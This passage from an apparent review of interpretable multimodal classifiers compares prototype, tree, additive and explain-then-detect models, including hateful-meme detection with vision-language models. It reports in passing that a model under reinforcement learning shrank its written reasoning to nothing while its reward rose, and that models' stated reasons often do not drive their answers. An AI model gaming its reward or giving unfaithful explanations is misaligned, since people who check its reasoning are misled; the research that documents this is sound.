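Redundancy, $R$, is information that both modalities contain. Unique information, $U_1$ and $U_2$, is found in only one of them, and synergy, $S$, is available only when both are present. In the skunk and cactus example, neither the caption nor the picture alone carries any information about the label, but together they determine it, so all the information is synergy. An additive model can still work when synergy is high. The rule about an insult and a person also involves synergy, and an additive model with a threshold handles it.

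*Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) applies this kind of measure to 20 models on six benchmarks. On MMBench, MMStar and POPE, synergy mattered more than information found only in the text. On MMMU, PMC-VQA and Reefknot, text alone accounted for over 60% of the information, although these benchmarks include images. As with EMAP, the importance of combining modalities varies greatly between datasets. These results don't show how many points an additive version of a current model would lose.

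Estimated synergy also depends on the network's design. *Efficient Quantification of Multimodal Interaction at Sample Level* (2025) varies the layer at which a network starts mixing modalities. When it mixed them from the start, estimated synergy was 1.445 and redundancy 1.238. When it processed them separately for the first four layers, synergy fell to 0.181 and redundancy rose to 2.335, while the total stayed roughly the same. So when modalities overlap, a network can get much the same information with or without combining them. *InfMasking* (2026) adds that a powerful fusion step may learn to rely on the most predictive modality and neglect the rest.

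Medical images provide a more direct comparison. In *Cross-modal ultra-scale learning with tri-modalities of renal biopsy images* (2025), a network that fuses three kinds of microscope image generally diagnoses kidney disease better than a majority vote among three models, one for each kind. But a majority vote gives a prediction made with 51% confidence the same weight as one made with 99%. Adding the models' scores instead might have narrowed the gap.

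### Giving combinations their own terms

A model can keep the sum and include extra terms for combinations. Tsai, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Multimodal Routing*, did this for video clips of people speaking. Their model computes seven features: one each for the words, the voice and the face, one for each pair and one for all three. The score for label $j$, such as "happy", is

$$\text{score}_j = \sum_{i=1}^{7} p_i \, r_{ij} \, c_{ij}$$

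where $p_i$ measures how active feature $i$ is, $r_{ij}$ is the share of that feature that goes to label $j$, and $c_{ij}$ measures how well its content matches the label. The model works out the shares anew for each clip, sending more of a feature to the labels it agrees with.

In one clip, a reviewer frowns and advises people who dislike musicals not to see a film. The correct label is neutral, although the word "don't" might suggest a negative opinion. The model gave a high weight to the feature that combines words and face, which Tsai and colleagues consider the right basis for the label.

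Multimodal Routing takes its features from the same kind of network as MulT (Multimodal Transformer), so MulT is a close black-box counterpart. On CMU-MOSEI, Multimodal Routing was 0.8 points less accurate at telling positive from negative opinions (81.7% against 82.5%). On IEMOCAP, a collection of clips labelled with emotions, it trailed MulT by 3.4 points for happiness, 2.0 for neutral clips and 1.0 for sadness, and led by 0.5 for anger. Tsai and colleagues also tested a simpler sum that they call a generalised additive model, which trailed MulT by 3.0 points on CMU-MOSEI. This sum included the features that already mix modalities, so the gap doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by adding up separate contributions from each modality.

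A user of Multimodal Routing learns that the words and the face mattered together, but not what about them mattered. The ranking of the features can also mislead, because Tsai and colleagues display the weight $p_i r_{ij}$ but leave out the match $c_{ij}$. A feature adds the product of its weight and its match to the score, so one with a displayed weight of 0.8 and a match of 0.1 adds 0.08, while one with a weight of 0.2 and a match of 2 adds 0.4.

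*MultiModN* (Swamy, Satayeva and colleagues, 2023) lets the modalities mix but processes them one at a time. The model updates a list of numbers, called the state, with each modality and can output a prediction after every update. In an invented example, a doctor might see the estimated risk of an enlarged heart start at 60%, fall to 45% after the x-ray and reach 20% after the notes. Each drop depends on what the model processed before it, so a different order could credit the x-ray and the notes with different drops. The final prediction also comes from the last state, not from the displayed percentages.

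Swamy and colleagues compared MultiModN with a network that used the same pretrained embeddings, concatenated. MultiModN matched the network on all ten tasks, which came from medicine, education and weather forecasting. Small losses could have gone unnoticed, because the two medical tasks had only 921 patients across training, validation and testing. On one weather task, the network did no better than chance, so matching or outperforming it there proves little. A transformer was a better comparison. MultiModN outperformed it in 7 of 20 comparisons, was statistically indistinguishable in 11 and scored 0.01 lower in 2.

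### Trees over words, voices and faces

A decision tree can test the caption first and then apply a different test to the picture on each branch. Two levels of tests are enough to classify the four skunk and cactus memes. But the usual training method, which chooses one test at a time, may never find that tree, because any first test leaves half the memes on each branch hateful and so looks useless.

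In *Interpretable Multimodal Classification with Linear Discriminant Tree Ensembles*, Moattari (2026) groups similar words, sounds and facial expressions into clusters, describes each clip by the clusters that occur in it, and classifies the clips with trees. An ordinary tree tests one cluster at a time, while a linear discriminant tree tests whether a weighted sum of many clusters exceeds a threshold, with weights chosen to separate the two classes at that point in the tree. A forest combines the votes of many trees, and boosting adds trees in sequence to correct earlier mistakes.

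The table compares MulT with the linear discriminant forest on IEMOCAP and with ordinary boosted trees on CMU-MOSI, where the boosted trees had the highest modified F1.

| Task | Model | Accuracy | F1 | Modified F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP, happy | MulT | 86.5% | 84.8% | 46.0% |
| | Discriminant forest | 86.3% | 83.5% | 67.8% |
| IEMOCAP, sad | MulT | 82.0% | 82.0% | 66.6% |
| | Discriminant forest | 81.4% | 80.8% | 69.5% |
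| CMU-MOSI, opinion | MulT | 66.2% | 76.4% | 62.9% |
| | Boosted trees | 72.1% | 72.1% | 71.3% |

On standard F1, MulT wins all three tasks, by 1.2 to 4.3 points. On Moattari's modified F1, the trees win all three, by as much as 21.8 points. The modified version is

$$\frac{\text{caught}}{\text{caught} + \frac{1}{2}\,\text{missed} + \frac{1}{2m}\,\text{false alarms}}$$

where $m$ is the number of negative cases for each positive one. It rewards models that flag generously. Of the two invented meme classifiers used earlier to compare measures, the one that flags more memes leads by 6 points in ordinary F1 and by 27.5 points in this version. Such a measure suits a clinic that cares mainly about missed cases, but it doesn't show that trees match MulT in general.

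Accuracy on IEMOCAP is also weak evidence. Moattari gives Multimodal Routing an accuracy of 85.6% and an F1 of 79.0% for happiness, and 79.4% and 70.3% for sadness. If 85.6% of the clips aren't happy and 79.4% aren't sad, a program that always answered "no" would get exactly these four scores, with F1 averaged over both answers by class size. But that program's modified F1 would be 0, and Moattari lists 50.0% and 70.3%, so the explanation doesn't fit everything. If the explanation is right, both MulT and the forest are less than a point more accurate on happiness than always answering "no". Tsai and colleagues had reported higher accuracies for MulT, 90.7% for happiness and 86.7% for sadness. The forest would trail those by 4.4 and 5.3 points, though the two tests may have used the data differently.

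The 66.2% accuracy for MulT on CMU-MOSI looks too low, since Song and colleagues measured 72.2% on the same dataset. The three linear discriminant versions had F1 scores between 49.4% and 61.9% on this dataset, much worse than the boosted trees.

### Can anyone read the forest?

Nobody could check a decision by a large forest of linear discriminant trees by following every step, even though each step is simple arithmetic. Moattari's ordinary random forest has 200 trees, and the linear discriminant trees are up to ten questions deep. In a forest of 200 such trees, one clip could pass through 2,000 questions, each a weighted sum over many clusters. A reader would also need to know what every cluster stands for, and some of Moattari's analyses use 1,600 clusters.

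A single tree is easier to follow than a forest, but its accuracy depends on the kind of split it uses. Averaged over happiness and sadness, MulT has an F1 of 83.4% and the discriminant forest 82.2%. One linear discriminant tree reaches 81.6%, while one ordinary tree reaches 76.3%, or 78.2% when trained on all of the more common negative clips. The ordinary tree is the only version whose splits a person could easily read, and it scores 5 to 7 points below MulT. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes the same trade-off on tabular data, where methods that build on basic decision trees perform much better but are less interpretable.

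Moattari ranks the clusters by their importance across the whole ensemble instead of showing the trees. The ranking uses a new formula that gives more weight to questions that group the positive cases together. For IEMOCAP, human annotators gave the explanations from this formula 24.87 out of 36 points, compared with 15.55 for the standard formula. The new formula put words such as "awesome" and "ashamed" near the top, while the standard formula often put words like "the" there. These results show that the explanations look sensible, but not that they reflect how the ensemble reached a particular decision. Moattari also observes that the most accurate ensemble usually gets the lowest interpretability score.

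### Deciding from five pieces of evidence

A decision may be easier to check if it depends on only a few inputs. In *Tree-of-Evidence*, Nnamdi, Marteau and colleagues (2026) tested this on intensive-care records. The main task was to predict death in hospital from the first 24 hours of data. One network scores the hourly measurements, another scores the radiology reports, and the model adds the two scores. Both networks also receive findings from the latest chest x-ray and heart tracing.

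A search then looks for a small set of evidence that reproduces the model's prediction. Each piece of evidence is either one hour of measurements or a few sentences from a report. The search adds one piece at a time and keeps the eight best sets at each step, favouring those that give the same decision as the full data with nearly the same probability.

The model had an AUC of 0.806 with all the data, 0.800 with five pieces, and 0.783 with one. Across six tasks, including one on faults in computer systems, keeping only five pieces lowered performance by 0.6 to 1.4 points. SHAP, a common post-hoc method, did equally well at picking five pieces (0.801) but worse at picking one (0.764).

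These small losses don't show that five pieces are enough to make the prediction, because the search uses the model's prediction from all the data. It selects hours that keep the predicted risk of death high if the model predicted death, or low if it predicted survival, so the selection carries information from the hours left out. Nnamdi and colleagues also tested a version that takes the five pieces its selector networks rank highest, without using the full prediction. Its AUC was 0.774, about 3 points below the full model, although results varied considerably between training runs. That drop is the better estimate of the performance lost by predicting from five pieces. The AUC is close to the 0.775 of a concept bottleneck with 24 clinical concepts.

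The search is still useful for spotting doubtful predictions. It ran out of steps without finding enough evidence in 30.2% of cases where the model wrongly predicted a death, compared with 7.2% of cases where it correctly predicted one.

Nnamdi and colleagues argue that a search is necessary because evidence from different modalities can interact. For example, a report of fluid in the lungs can change what a drop in oxygen means. But their model adds the scores for measurements and reports, so the report contributes the same amount whatever the oxygen readings are. In their example patient, adding the sentences about fluid lowered the search's measure of sufficient evidence from 0.840 to 0.833.

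## Does writing an explanation before the answer make a model less accurate?

Developers can also ask a vision-language model, such as the one RA-HMD is built on, to give its reasons in ordinary sentences. In tests on memes, models that wrote their reasons first have often scored lower than models that gave only a label. In one comparison, the gap ranged from half a point to 12 points. Newer training methods have removed that gap, but the written reasons may still reveal little about how the model reached its answer.

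### Answering at once or after a paragraph of reasons

A vision-language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token from the picture, the prompt and whatever it has written so far. In direct detection, the prompt asks whether a meme is hateful and the model immediately writes "yes" or "no". In explain-then-detect, it first writes a passage of reasoning, which then becomes part of the text from which it computes the answer. If $x$ is the meme with its prompt, $e$ an explanation and $y$ an answer, the chance of that answer is

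$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{e} P(e \mid x)\, P(y \mid e, x)$$

Suppose that for the skunk meme, a model has a 0.7 probability of writing that the caption insults the reader's smell and a 0.3 probability of writing that it is a compliment. The probability that it then answers "hateful" is 0.9 after the first explanation and 0.2 after the second, so the overall probability is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. Because the answer here depends on the explanation, a bad explanation can lead the model to the wrong label.

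But the last factor in the formula contains both $x$ and $e$, because the model can still see the meme when it writes its answer. The probability of "hateful" could be 0.69 after either explanation, in which case the explanation would have no effect on the answer. A pure concept bottleneck rules this out, but explain-then-detect is more like a bottleneck with a bypass. It is therefore interpretable by design only to the extent that the answer depends on the explanation.

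### ExPO-HM: explanations without the loss

Mei, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *ExPO-HM* using Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model. Their lead author also developed RA-HMD, the strongest direct detector in the comparison. The table gives macro F1 for the seven-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5-VL on Hateful Memes, MAMI and PrideMM.

| System | Writes reasons first? | Hateful Memes | MAMI | PrideMM |
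|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on labels | No | 75.0% | 78.1% | 75.6% |
| Fine-tuned on labels | Yes | 74.5% | 72.8% | 68.3% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | Yes | 74.5% | 76.8% | 73.2% |
| RA-HMD | No | 80.2% | 81.0% | 77.8% |
| ExPO-HM | Yes | 81.1% | 82.3% | 78.7% |

Asking for reasons first lowered the fine-tuned model's score by 0.5 to 7.3 points. The comparison is somewhat biased against explanations, because this model was trained to give only labels but had to write reasons during the test. Mei and colleagues used this model because fine-tuning a model on its own successful explanations gave even worse results. Reinforcement learning, which trains the model to explain, reduced the largest loss to 2.4 points. The losses were greater for a smaller version of Qwen2.5-VL with three billion weights, reaching 12.3 points with one training method.

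Mei and colleagues see two causes. The explanations often failed to identify whom a meme attacked or how, which misled the model when it chose the label. Training that rewards only a correct yes or no also gives little guidance on what a good explanation contains. Their remedy, ExPO-HM, has three steps modeled on how human moderators learn their job.

In the first step, the model learns to pick the right kinds of attack or targets for each meme. The prompt includes a policy manual that lists the options, with descriptions from the dataset's annotation guidelines.

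The second step uses a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. The model writes several explanations and answers for the same meme, each response gets a reward, and training makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely. For the first half of this step, the model has to name the kind of attack or the target. After that, half of the questions are yes-or-no questions.

The third ingredient is an extra reward based on how certain the model is of its answer $d$ after writing the explanation:

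$$H = -\sum_{d} P(d \mid e, x)\, \ln P(d \mid e, x)$$

This entropy is 0.69 if "yes" and "no" are equally likely, 0.50 for an 80/20 split, and 0.10 for a 98/2 split. A correct answer earns a bonus of 0.2 if the entropy is at most 0.1, and the bonus shrinks to zero as the entropy rises to 0.5. A confident wrong answer loses 0.05.

With all three additions, the seven-billion-weight model scored 3.1 to 6.1 points higher than direct fine-tuning. Its lead over RA-HMD is 0.9 to 1.3 points, which could be chance on test sets of about 500 to 1,000 memes. On Hateful Memes, the model scored 74.5% without the additions. Including the manual raised the score to 75.8%, then adding the order of the tasks raised it to 78.4% and the certainty reward to 81.1%. All four versions wrote their reasons before the answer, so the 6.6-point gain came entirely from how Mei and colleagues trained them.

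These results don't show that explaining made the model more accurate. A direct classifier trained on the manual and the same sequence of tasks might gain just as much.

U-CoT+, one of the older systems in the comparison, is closer to a true bottleneck. One model describes the meme in words, and a second model that can't process pictures reasons about the description and gives the answer. Its developers adapted it with prompts alone, yet it scored 79.9% on MAMI, 1.8 points above the fine-tuned direct model. It scored 2.6 points below that model on Hateful Memes and 4.2 below it on PrideMM.

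### Learn Before You Judge: explaining first in training only

In *Learn Before You Judge*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute the loss of accuracy to training a model to explain and label at the same time. One possible reason is that standard fine-tuning gives every token the same weight, as Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) note in *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection*. If an explanation has 100 tokens and the label has one, the label accounts for about 1% of the total weight in training.

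Xu and colleagues therefore train their system, ProKDA, in three stages. Before training, GPT-4o proposes Wikipedia searches for each training meme and uses the results to explain what the text and the picture each convey and what they mean together. For a meme that mentions the Holocaust, for example, the explanation would draw on the history of the event and of antisemitism.

In the first stage, the model learns to write these explanations along with the label and the target of the attack. In the second stage, it trains on the label alone. The third stage reuses the training memes that the model classifies with low confidence (a probability below 0.6 for its top answer, or 0.8 for the smaller model) and trains it to give the correct label a higher probability than the wrong one.

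This table gives accuracy for the same seven-billion-weight model that Mei and colleagues used:

| Training | Hateful Memes | MAMI | PrideMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation and label together | 72.0% | 75.0% | 76.5% |
| Label only | 75.6% | 78.9% | 77.7% |
| ProKDA | 83.5% | 83.1% | 80.3% |

Training on explanations and labels together lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 3.9 points compared with training on labels alone, and by 5.2 to 7.8 points in the three-billion-weight version. ProKDA is more accurate than both training methods on all three datasets. On Hateful Memes, its accuracy is close to the human annotators' 84.7%. Its macro F1 is also 0.8 to 2.3 points higher than ExPO-HM's on each dataset.

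However, ProKDA labels each example without first writing an explanation. In the detection test, it is prompted to answer only "yes" or "no", and it writes the explanation in response to a separate prompt. By the definitions used here, ProKDA is a black box with post-hoc explanations, although Xu and colleagues present it as a method for explainable detection. Its scores show that learning to explain can make a model better at labelling, but they don't measure how accurate a model is when it must write the explanation first.

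Removing stages shows how much the explanations contributed. On Hateful Memes, adding the first stage before the second raised the score from 75.6% to 81.9%. With the third stage included, adding the first raised the score less, by 3.1 points (from 80.4% to 83.5%). Part of the benefit may come from the facts the explanations contain from Wikipedia and GPT-4o.

### Explaining, or learning to explain?

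ExPO-HM shows that a model can write its reasons first and still match the best direct detector. ProKDA shows that explanations help if the label gets its own training stage. Together, they suggest that most of the loss in earlier systems came from how developers trained them to explain. A smaller part may come from writing the explanation before the answer. After ProKDA's first stage alone, a model trained on explanations and labels that answered immediately reached 74.7% on Hateful Memes, while a model trained on the same explanations that wrote one before answering reached 72.0%. The two used different output formats, so the 2.7-point difference is only a rough estimate of the effect of writing first.

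Kmainasi and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL, a newer model with eight billion weights, to give a label followed by an explanation. In one version, the model also learned to write step-by-step reasoning before the label, from examples generated by GPT-4.1. On Hateful Memes, accuracy was 79.2% with the reasoning and 78.1% without it. On ArMeme, a collection of Arabic memes that the model sorts by whether they are propaganda, accuracy was 70.3% with the reasoning and 69.3% without it. These are single training runs, so a difference of one point may be noise, but there is no sign that the reasoning reduced accuracy.

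After reinforcement learning, the reasoning model reached 82.0% on Hateful Memes, 4 points above the same family of models with an ordinary classification head. On ArMeme, the reasoning model was 4 points less accurate than the model with a classification head (72.6% against 76.6%), but their macro F1 scores were almost the same (59.7% and 59.4%).

### More formal explanations

If a model is prompted without further training, the training method can't explain a change in its accuracy. Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) ran 2,080 such experiments with four models in *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*. The models classified only images, which showed flowers, pets, everyday objects and textures. Each prompt showed one or five labelled pictures for each of two to four classes and asked for the class of a new picture.

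The five versions of the prompt required increasingly formal explanations. The strictest required axioms in description logic, a language for defining categories precisely. An axiom might state that a flower belongs to a certain species if and only if it has five petals and a yellow centre. The model then had to list which of these features the new picture showed and identify which axiom applied.

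| Explanation requested | All four models | Qwen3 VL 8B | Other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8% | 95.1% | 93.3% |
| A few sentences | 93.6% | 92.7% | 93.9% |
| List of visible features | 93.1% | 93.8% | 92.8% |
| If-then rules | 92.3% | 92.4% | 92.2% |
| Logical axioms | 90.1% | 83.0% | 92.5% |

Average accuracy fell at every step as the required explanation became more formal, from 93.8% with no explanation to 90.1% with logical axioms. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues conclude that deciding and explaining at once is harder than deciding alone. But most of the drop comes from one small model, Qwen3 VL 8B, when it had to write logical axioms. Without that model, the drop is 0.8 points. Explanations in ordinary sentences, which a moderator would read, lowered the average by only 0.2 points.

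The axioms were often poor. A separate language model rated their logical coherence at 2.97 out of 5, compared with 4.84 for explanations in sentences. Qwen3 VL 8B's axioms scored 1.06 out of 5 for mentioning the relevant things in the picture. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues suspect that developers haven't trained these models to write formal logic while classifying. Axioms didn't always reduce accuracy, though. Llama 4 Scout classified textures correctly 86.1% of the time with axioms and 76.4% without any explanation.

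### How well do general-purpose models classify memes?

The most advanced general-purpose models still perform worse than much smaller ones trained on memes. *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (Sharma and Patil, 2026) tested four models from the top of a leaderboard in April 2026 on the 354 test memes of HarMeme. The models had their internal reasoning switched on but output only a 0 or 1. The last column shows the average number of tokens each model generated per meme.

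| Model | Accuracy | AUC | Tokens written per meme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 77.8 | 34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.5% | 60.7 | 115 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.4% | 58.4 | 409 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 61.8% | 52.0 | 845 |

RA-HMD reached 88.1% after training on the same dataset, while Kimi K2.6 scored below the 65% that a classifier would get by labelling every meme harmless. Part of the gap is probably because the general-purpose models had no examples showing where HarMeme's annotators drew the line between harmful and harmless. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have also released stronger models since then.

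The models that wrote the most were the least accurate, but they differ in so many other ways that this is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning. A fairer test is to compare two prompts on the same model. Saha, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm*, and Kmainasi and colleagues both ran this test on Hateful Memes and got opposite results. The scores are macro F1.

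| Model | Tested by | Label with a short explanation | Step-by-step reasoning first | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Saha and colleagues | 71.7% | 67.1% | −4.6 points |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | Saha and colleagues | 52.9% | 42.0% | −10.9 points |
| GPT-4.1 | Kmainasi and colleagues | 70.0% | 71.9% | +1.9 points |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | Kmainasi and colleagues | 65.2% | 69.4% | +4.2 points |

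Reasoning before answering lowered the scores of six of the seven models Saha and colleagues tested, but raised the scores of seven of the nine Kmainasi and colleagues tested. The same Qwen model lost 10.9 points in one paper and gained 4.2 in the other. The wording of the prompt and the choice of test memes therefore seem to matter at least as much as whether a model reasons first. Both teams asked the models for a short explanation even without the reasoning step, so the results don't show how the models would score if they gave only a label.

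GPT-5.5's better score of 71.7% is far below the 81.1% of ExPO-HM and the 83.4% of ProKDA, which were both trained on the task. Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues (2026) found in *AHA-Memes* that fine-tuned open models were also the best at detecting hate in Arabic memes, in a benchmark that included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Companies' safety filters are another obstacle. Mei and colleagues left OpenAI's reasoning models out of their comparison because the company's servers blocked over 30% of the requests. When a request is blocked, a moderator has to classify the meme without the model's help.

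### Do the stated reasons produce the answer?

A model can produce a good explanation and a correct label without the explanation causing the label. Mei and colleagues asked three people to judge whether each model's decisions followed logically from its explanations. They judged that all of ExPO-HM's decisions did, as did 96% of those from a model trained with standard reinforcement learning. But a model that chose the label "hateful" as soon as it processed the picture, and then wrote reasons to match, would also pass this test.

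ExPO-HM's certainty reward has the same limitation. Entropy is low whenever the model is confident in its answer, whether it became confident by writing the explanation or was confident from the start. Mei and colleagues treat low entropy as a sign of good reasoning because entropy correlates negatively (−0.78) with ratings from a language model that compares the explanations with human ones. But a highly rated explanation may still be unfaithful to how the model reached its answer.

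Some models give answers that don't even follow from their own stated reasoning. Saha and colleagues built MuPHI, a set of memes in which the picture and the caption are each harmless but the combination is harmful. Among six open models, the share of answers supported by the model's reasoning ranged from 70.8% to 95.8%, depending on the model and prompt.

Models often described the parts of a meme well but missed what they meant together. They mentioned the relevant evidence in the picture and the text in at least 87.5% of cases, but explained why the combination was harmful in only 52.1% to 76.0%. In one example, $100 bills emerge from a small machine under the caption "look like a million bucks". The model described the machine, the bills and the idiom correctly, but did not connect them to counterfeiting and labelled the meme harmless.

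Saha and colleagues also changed the caption or the picture so that the correct label flipped, for example by replacing the skunk with a rose. In nearly every setting, the models changed their answer for fewer than half of these pairs. The models classified both versions correctly for at most 35% of the pairs in MuPHI and 25% in Hateful Memes. If a model's explanation cites the skunk but its answer stays the same when the skunk is gone, the skunk did not determine the answer. Rewarding the model during training for finding and connecting the evidence raised the share of pairs with both versions correct by at most 5.4 percentage points.

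A more direct test is to alter the written reasons and see whether the answer changes, much as researchers correct the scores in a concept bottleneck. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues cite earlier work which found that language models' answers frequently don't depend on their written reasoning, and that the reasons they give are often plausible but misleading.

Kmainasi and colleagues found similar evidence by accident. During reinforcement learning, their model began to write shorter and sometimes empty reasoning while its reward kept rising, so it could evidently get the reward for correct labels with little or no written reasoning. When they added a reward for reasoning of a minimum length, accuracy rose from 81.2% to 82.0% on Hateful Memes and fell from 72.9% to 72.6% on ArMeme, so the longer reasoning made almost no difference to accuracy. The explanation that users see comes after the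 label, so it can't have influenced the label.

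## Were the comparisons fair, and do the explanations hold up?

Many of the accuracy gaps between interpretable and standard classifiers are smaller than 2 points, which test sets of the usual size can't measure reliably. The people who built the interpretable model also usually ran the comparison. The explanations need checking too, because a prototype or a retrieved case can decide the label and still give a reader the wrong idea of why.

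### What 832 patients can show

When Lopez Pellicer and colleagues replaced ProtoMedX's prototype vote with a neural layer, accuracy changed by 0.2 points, or about two of the 832 test patients. The standard error of an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ cases is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which for an accuracy of 90% on 832 patients is 1.04 percentage points. Another 832 patients from the same hospitals could easily move either score by a point.

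Both versions classified the same patients, though, so a paired test such as McNemar's can be more precise. It uses only the patients about whom exactly one version is right. If the neural layer alone is right about $b$ patients and the vote alone is right about $c$, then

$$\text{gap} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{standard error} \approx \frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

The published scores don't reveal $b$ and $c$, so the following two examples use invented values. If $b$ is 20 and $c$ is 22, the gap is −0.2 points with a standard error of 0.8, and the 95% confidence interval (1.96 standard errors either way) runs from −1.8 to 1.3. If $b$ is 74 and $c$ is 76, about what one would expect if the two versions made unrelated mistakes, the gap is the same but the interval runs from −3.1 to 2.6.

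Others can do this calculation only if a paper reports $b$ and $c$, or the prediction for each case. *Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Differentiating Ocular Surface Squamous Neoplasia*, which tested a commercial model on eye lesions, lists the lack of paired predictions and repeated runs among its limitations.

Repeated runs matter because training also introduces random variation. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) trained ProtoPNet four times on photographs of 200 bird species, each time with a different split between training and validation data. Its accuracy on the same test photographs averaged 70.2%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points.

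### Showing that a loss is small

An ordinary significance test checks whether the data contradict the assumption that the two classifiers are equally accurate. Both invented cases above would give "no significant difference" because both intervals include zero, but the second is compatible with a loss of 2.6 points. A small or noisy test can nearly always produce this result, so the result isn't evidence that the classifiers are equally accurate.

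The comparison in *MProtoNet* (2023) may have been too small to detect a loss of a few points. The paper tested a classifier of brain tumours from several kinds of MRI scan against an earlier prototype network, using a paired t-test over five rounds of cross-validation. It found no significant differences in balanced accuracy and concluded that the interpretable parts don't necessarily help or hurt. With only five pairs of scores, however, the average difference must exceed 2.78 standard errors to be significant. If the difference varied between rounds with a standard deviation of 3 points, an average loss of up to 3.7 points would not have been significant.

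In a non-inferiority test, the researchers fix a margin before seeing any results. This is the largest loss in performance they would accept for the sake of interpretability. The test assumes that the loss is at least that large unless the data show otherwise, which reverses the usual burden of proof. The interpretable model passes if the upper end of the confidence interval for the gap is below the margin. In the two invented cases, the upper ends are 1.3 and 2.6 points, so only the first passes with a margin of 2 points, and neither passes with a margin of 1 point.

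Researchers have to choose the margin before seeing the results, because someone who has already seen an upper limit of 1.3 points can decide that 1.5 was acceptable. Small margins also need large test sets. If two classifiers are equally accurate and exactly one of them is right in 5% of cases, it takes about 3,900 test cases to have an 80% chance of passing with a 1-point margin, but the Hateful Memes and MAMI test sets have only 1,000 each.

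Wu and colleagues put "Noninferior Accuracy" in a heading of their paper on eye tumours, but the main text gives no noninferiority margin and reports only that there were no significant differences. The confidence intervals are also surprisingly narrow. With about 57 patients, an accuracy of 90% would have a 95% interval of roughly 8 points either way, and F1 scores averaged over three tumours, one of them rare, should have intervals at least as wide. Yet the interval for the black box's F1 is less than 1.5 points either way. It probably describes how much the score varied among the five models from cross-validation, in which case it leaves out most of the uncertainty about new patients.

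### Tuning, baselines and what gets published

Unequal tuning can also bias a comparison. CAMP got 50 tuning trials per dataset and beat a neural head by 4.7 points, but in their conference presentation of CAMP, Lopez Pellicer and colleagues don't specify whether the neural head got the same number of trials.

A comparison is also unfair if only one model was tuned on the test data, because this inflates that model's score. If 50 equally good settings were each scored with an independent random error of 1 point, the best-scoring one would look about 2.2 points better than it is. The real inflation is smaller because settings tested on the same cases share some of their errors. To avoid this problem, Schlinge and colleagues kept a separate test set, which the original papers on the prototype networks they studied did not do.

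Giving every model the same settings isn't always fair either. To treat three prototype networks alike, Schlinge and colleagues gave all of them image features on a 7 by 7 grid. PIP-Net's developers had used a 28 by 28 grid, and its accuracy in the new comparison was about 8% lower than they had reported. Schlinge and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the coarser grid. That drop is larger than most of the accuracy gaps between prototype networks and black boxes.

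Some interpretable models have looked better than they are because they were compared with weak black boxes. An "interpretable" system can also contain a black box. *Deep Prototype Learning* describes a medical design that trains a prototype network to imitate a black box and then combines the two for the final prediction. Their combined accuracy doesn't show how well the prototype network performs alone.

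Easy tasks also hide losses because a small drop in accuracy can mean a large relative increase in errors. On four news categories, the smaller version of Moreau and colleagues' concept bottleneck lost only 0.8 percentage points of accuracy, but that raised the share of wrong labels by about half, from 1.5% to 2.3%.

Finally, a new interpretable model is easier to publish if it matches the black box's accuracy. Suppose 20 teams each build a model whose true accuracy is 1 point below the black box's, and each team measures the gap with a standard error of 0.8 points. By chance, about two of the teams will find their model at least as accurate as the black box. If only those two publish, readers will see an average lead of about 0.4 points instead of the true 1-point loss.

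We can't tell from published papers how strong this effect is, but comparisons of existing designs give some idea, because nobody running them has a new model to promote. *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024) compared three prototype networks with three black boxes on three collections of mammograms. The black boxes did better overall, but the prototype networks were competitive, and one had the highest AUC on one collection. One black box's F1 score had a standard deviation of 6 points, so a single run could have put it well ahead or well behind.

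### A checklist for the main studies

Four questions catch most of these problems:

1. Do both classifiers use the same encoder, trained in the same way?
2. Is the black box good for its task, with the same modalities and as much tuning?
3. Does the test keep all the classes?
4. Is the result precise enough to rule out a loss that would matter?

The last column of the table gives the main problem that remains, which is often the fourth.

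| Study and design | Same encoder? | Comparable black box? | Classes tested | Main remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thakur and colleagues, xDNN on memes | Yes, frozen | Weak | All | Single scores with no margin of error |
| Mei and colleagues, RA-HMD's neighbour vote on memes | Yes | Yes | All | Gaps of about three memes or fewer |
| Bahng and colleagues, prototypes for photographs and DNA | Yes, for each modality | None with both modalities | 516 species | DNA alone does better than the combination |
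| Lopez Pellicer and colleagues, ProtoMedX | Yes | Yes | All 3 | A gap of two patients, and two different accuracies for the vote |
| Lopez Pellicer and colleagues, CAMP | Yes, frozen | Neural head without CAMP's extra training | Varies by dataset | Unclear whether the tuning was equal |
| Moreau and colleagues, concept bottleneck | Yes, fine-tuned | Yes | 4 of 24 and 15 of 200 | No intervals in the main results |
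| Wu and colleagues, concepts for eye tumours | Yes | Yes | All 3 | About 57 test patients and no margin |
| Hessel and Lee, additive versions of trained models | Yes, the same model | Yes, for 2020 | Varies by dataset | Mostly small datasets |
| Mei and colleagues, ExPO-HM's written reasons | Same base model | Strong, but trained differently | All | A direct classifier might gain from the same training |

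The comparisons for RA-HMD's vote, ProtoMedX's vote and Hessel and Lee's additive models are the cleanest, because they change only the last step of the computation. RA-HMD and ProtoMedX also have some of the smallest performance gaps. If the papers reported how often the two versions of each model disagreed, readers could tell whether those gaps could hide a loss of a point or two.

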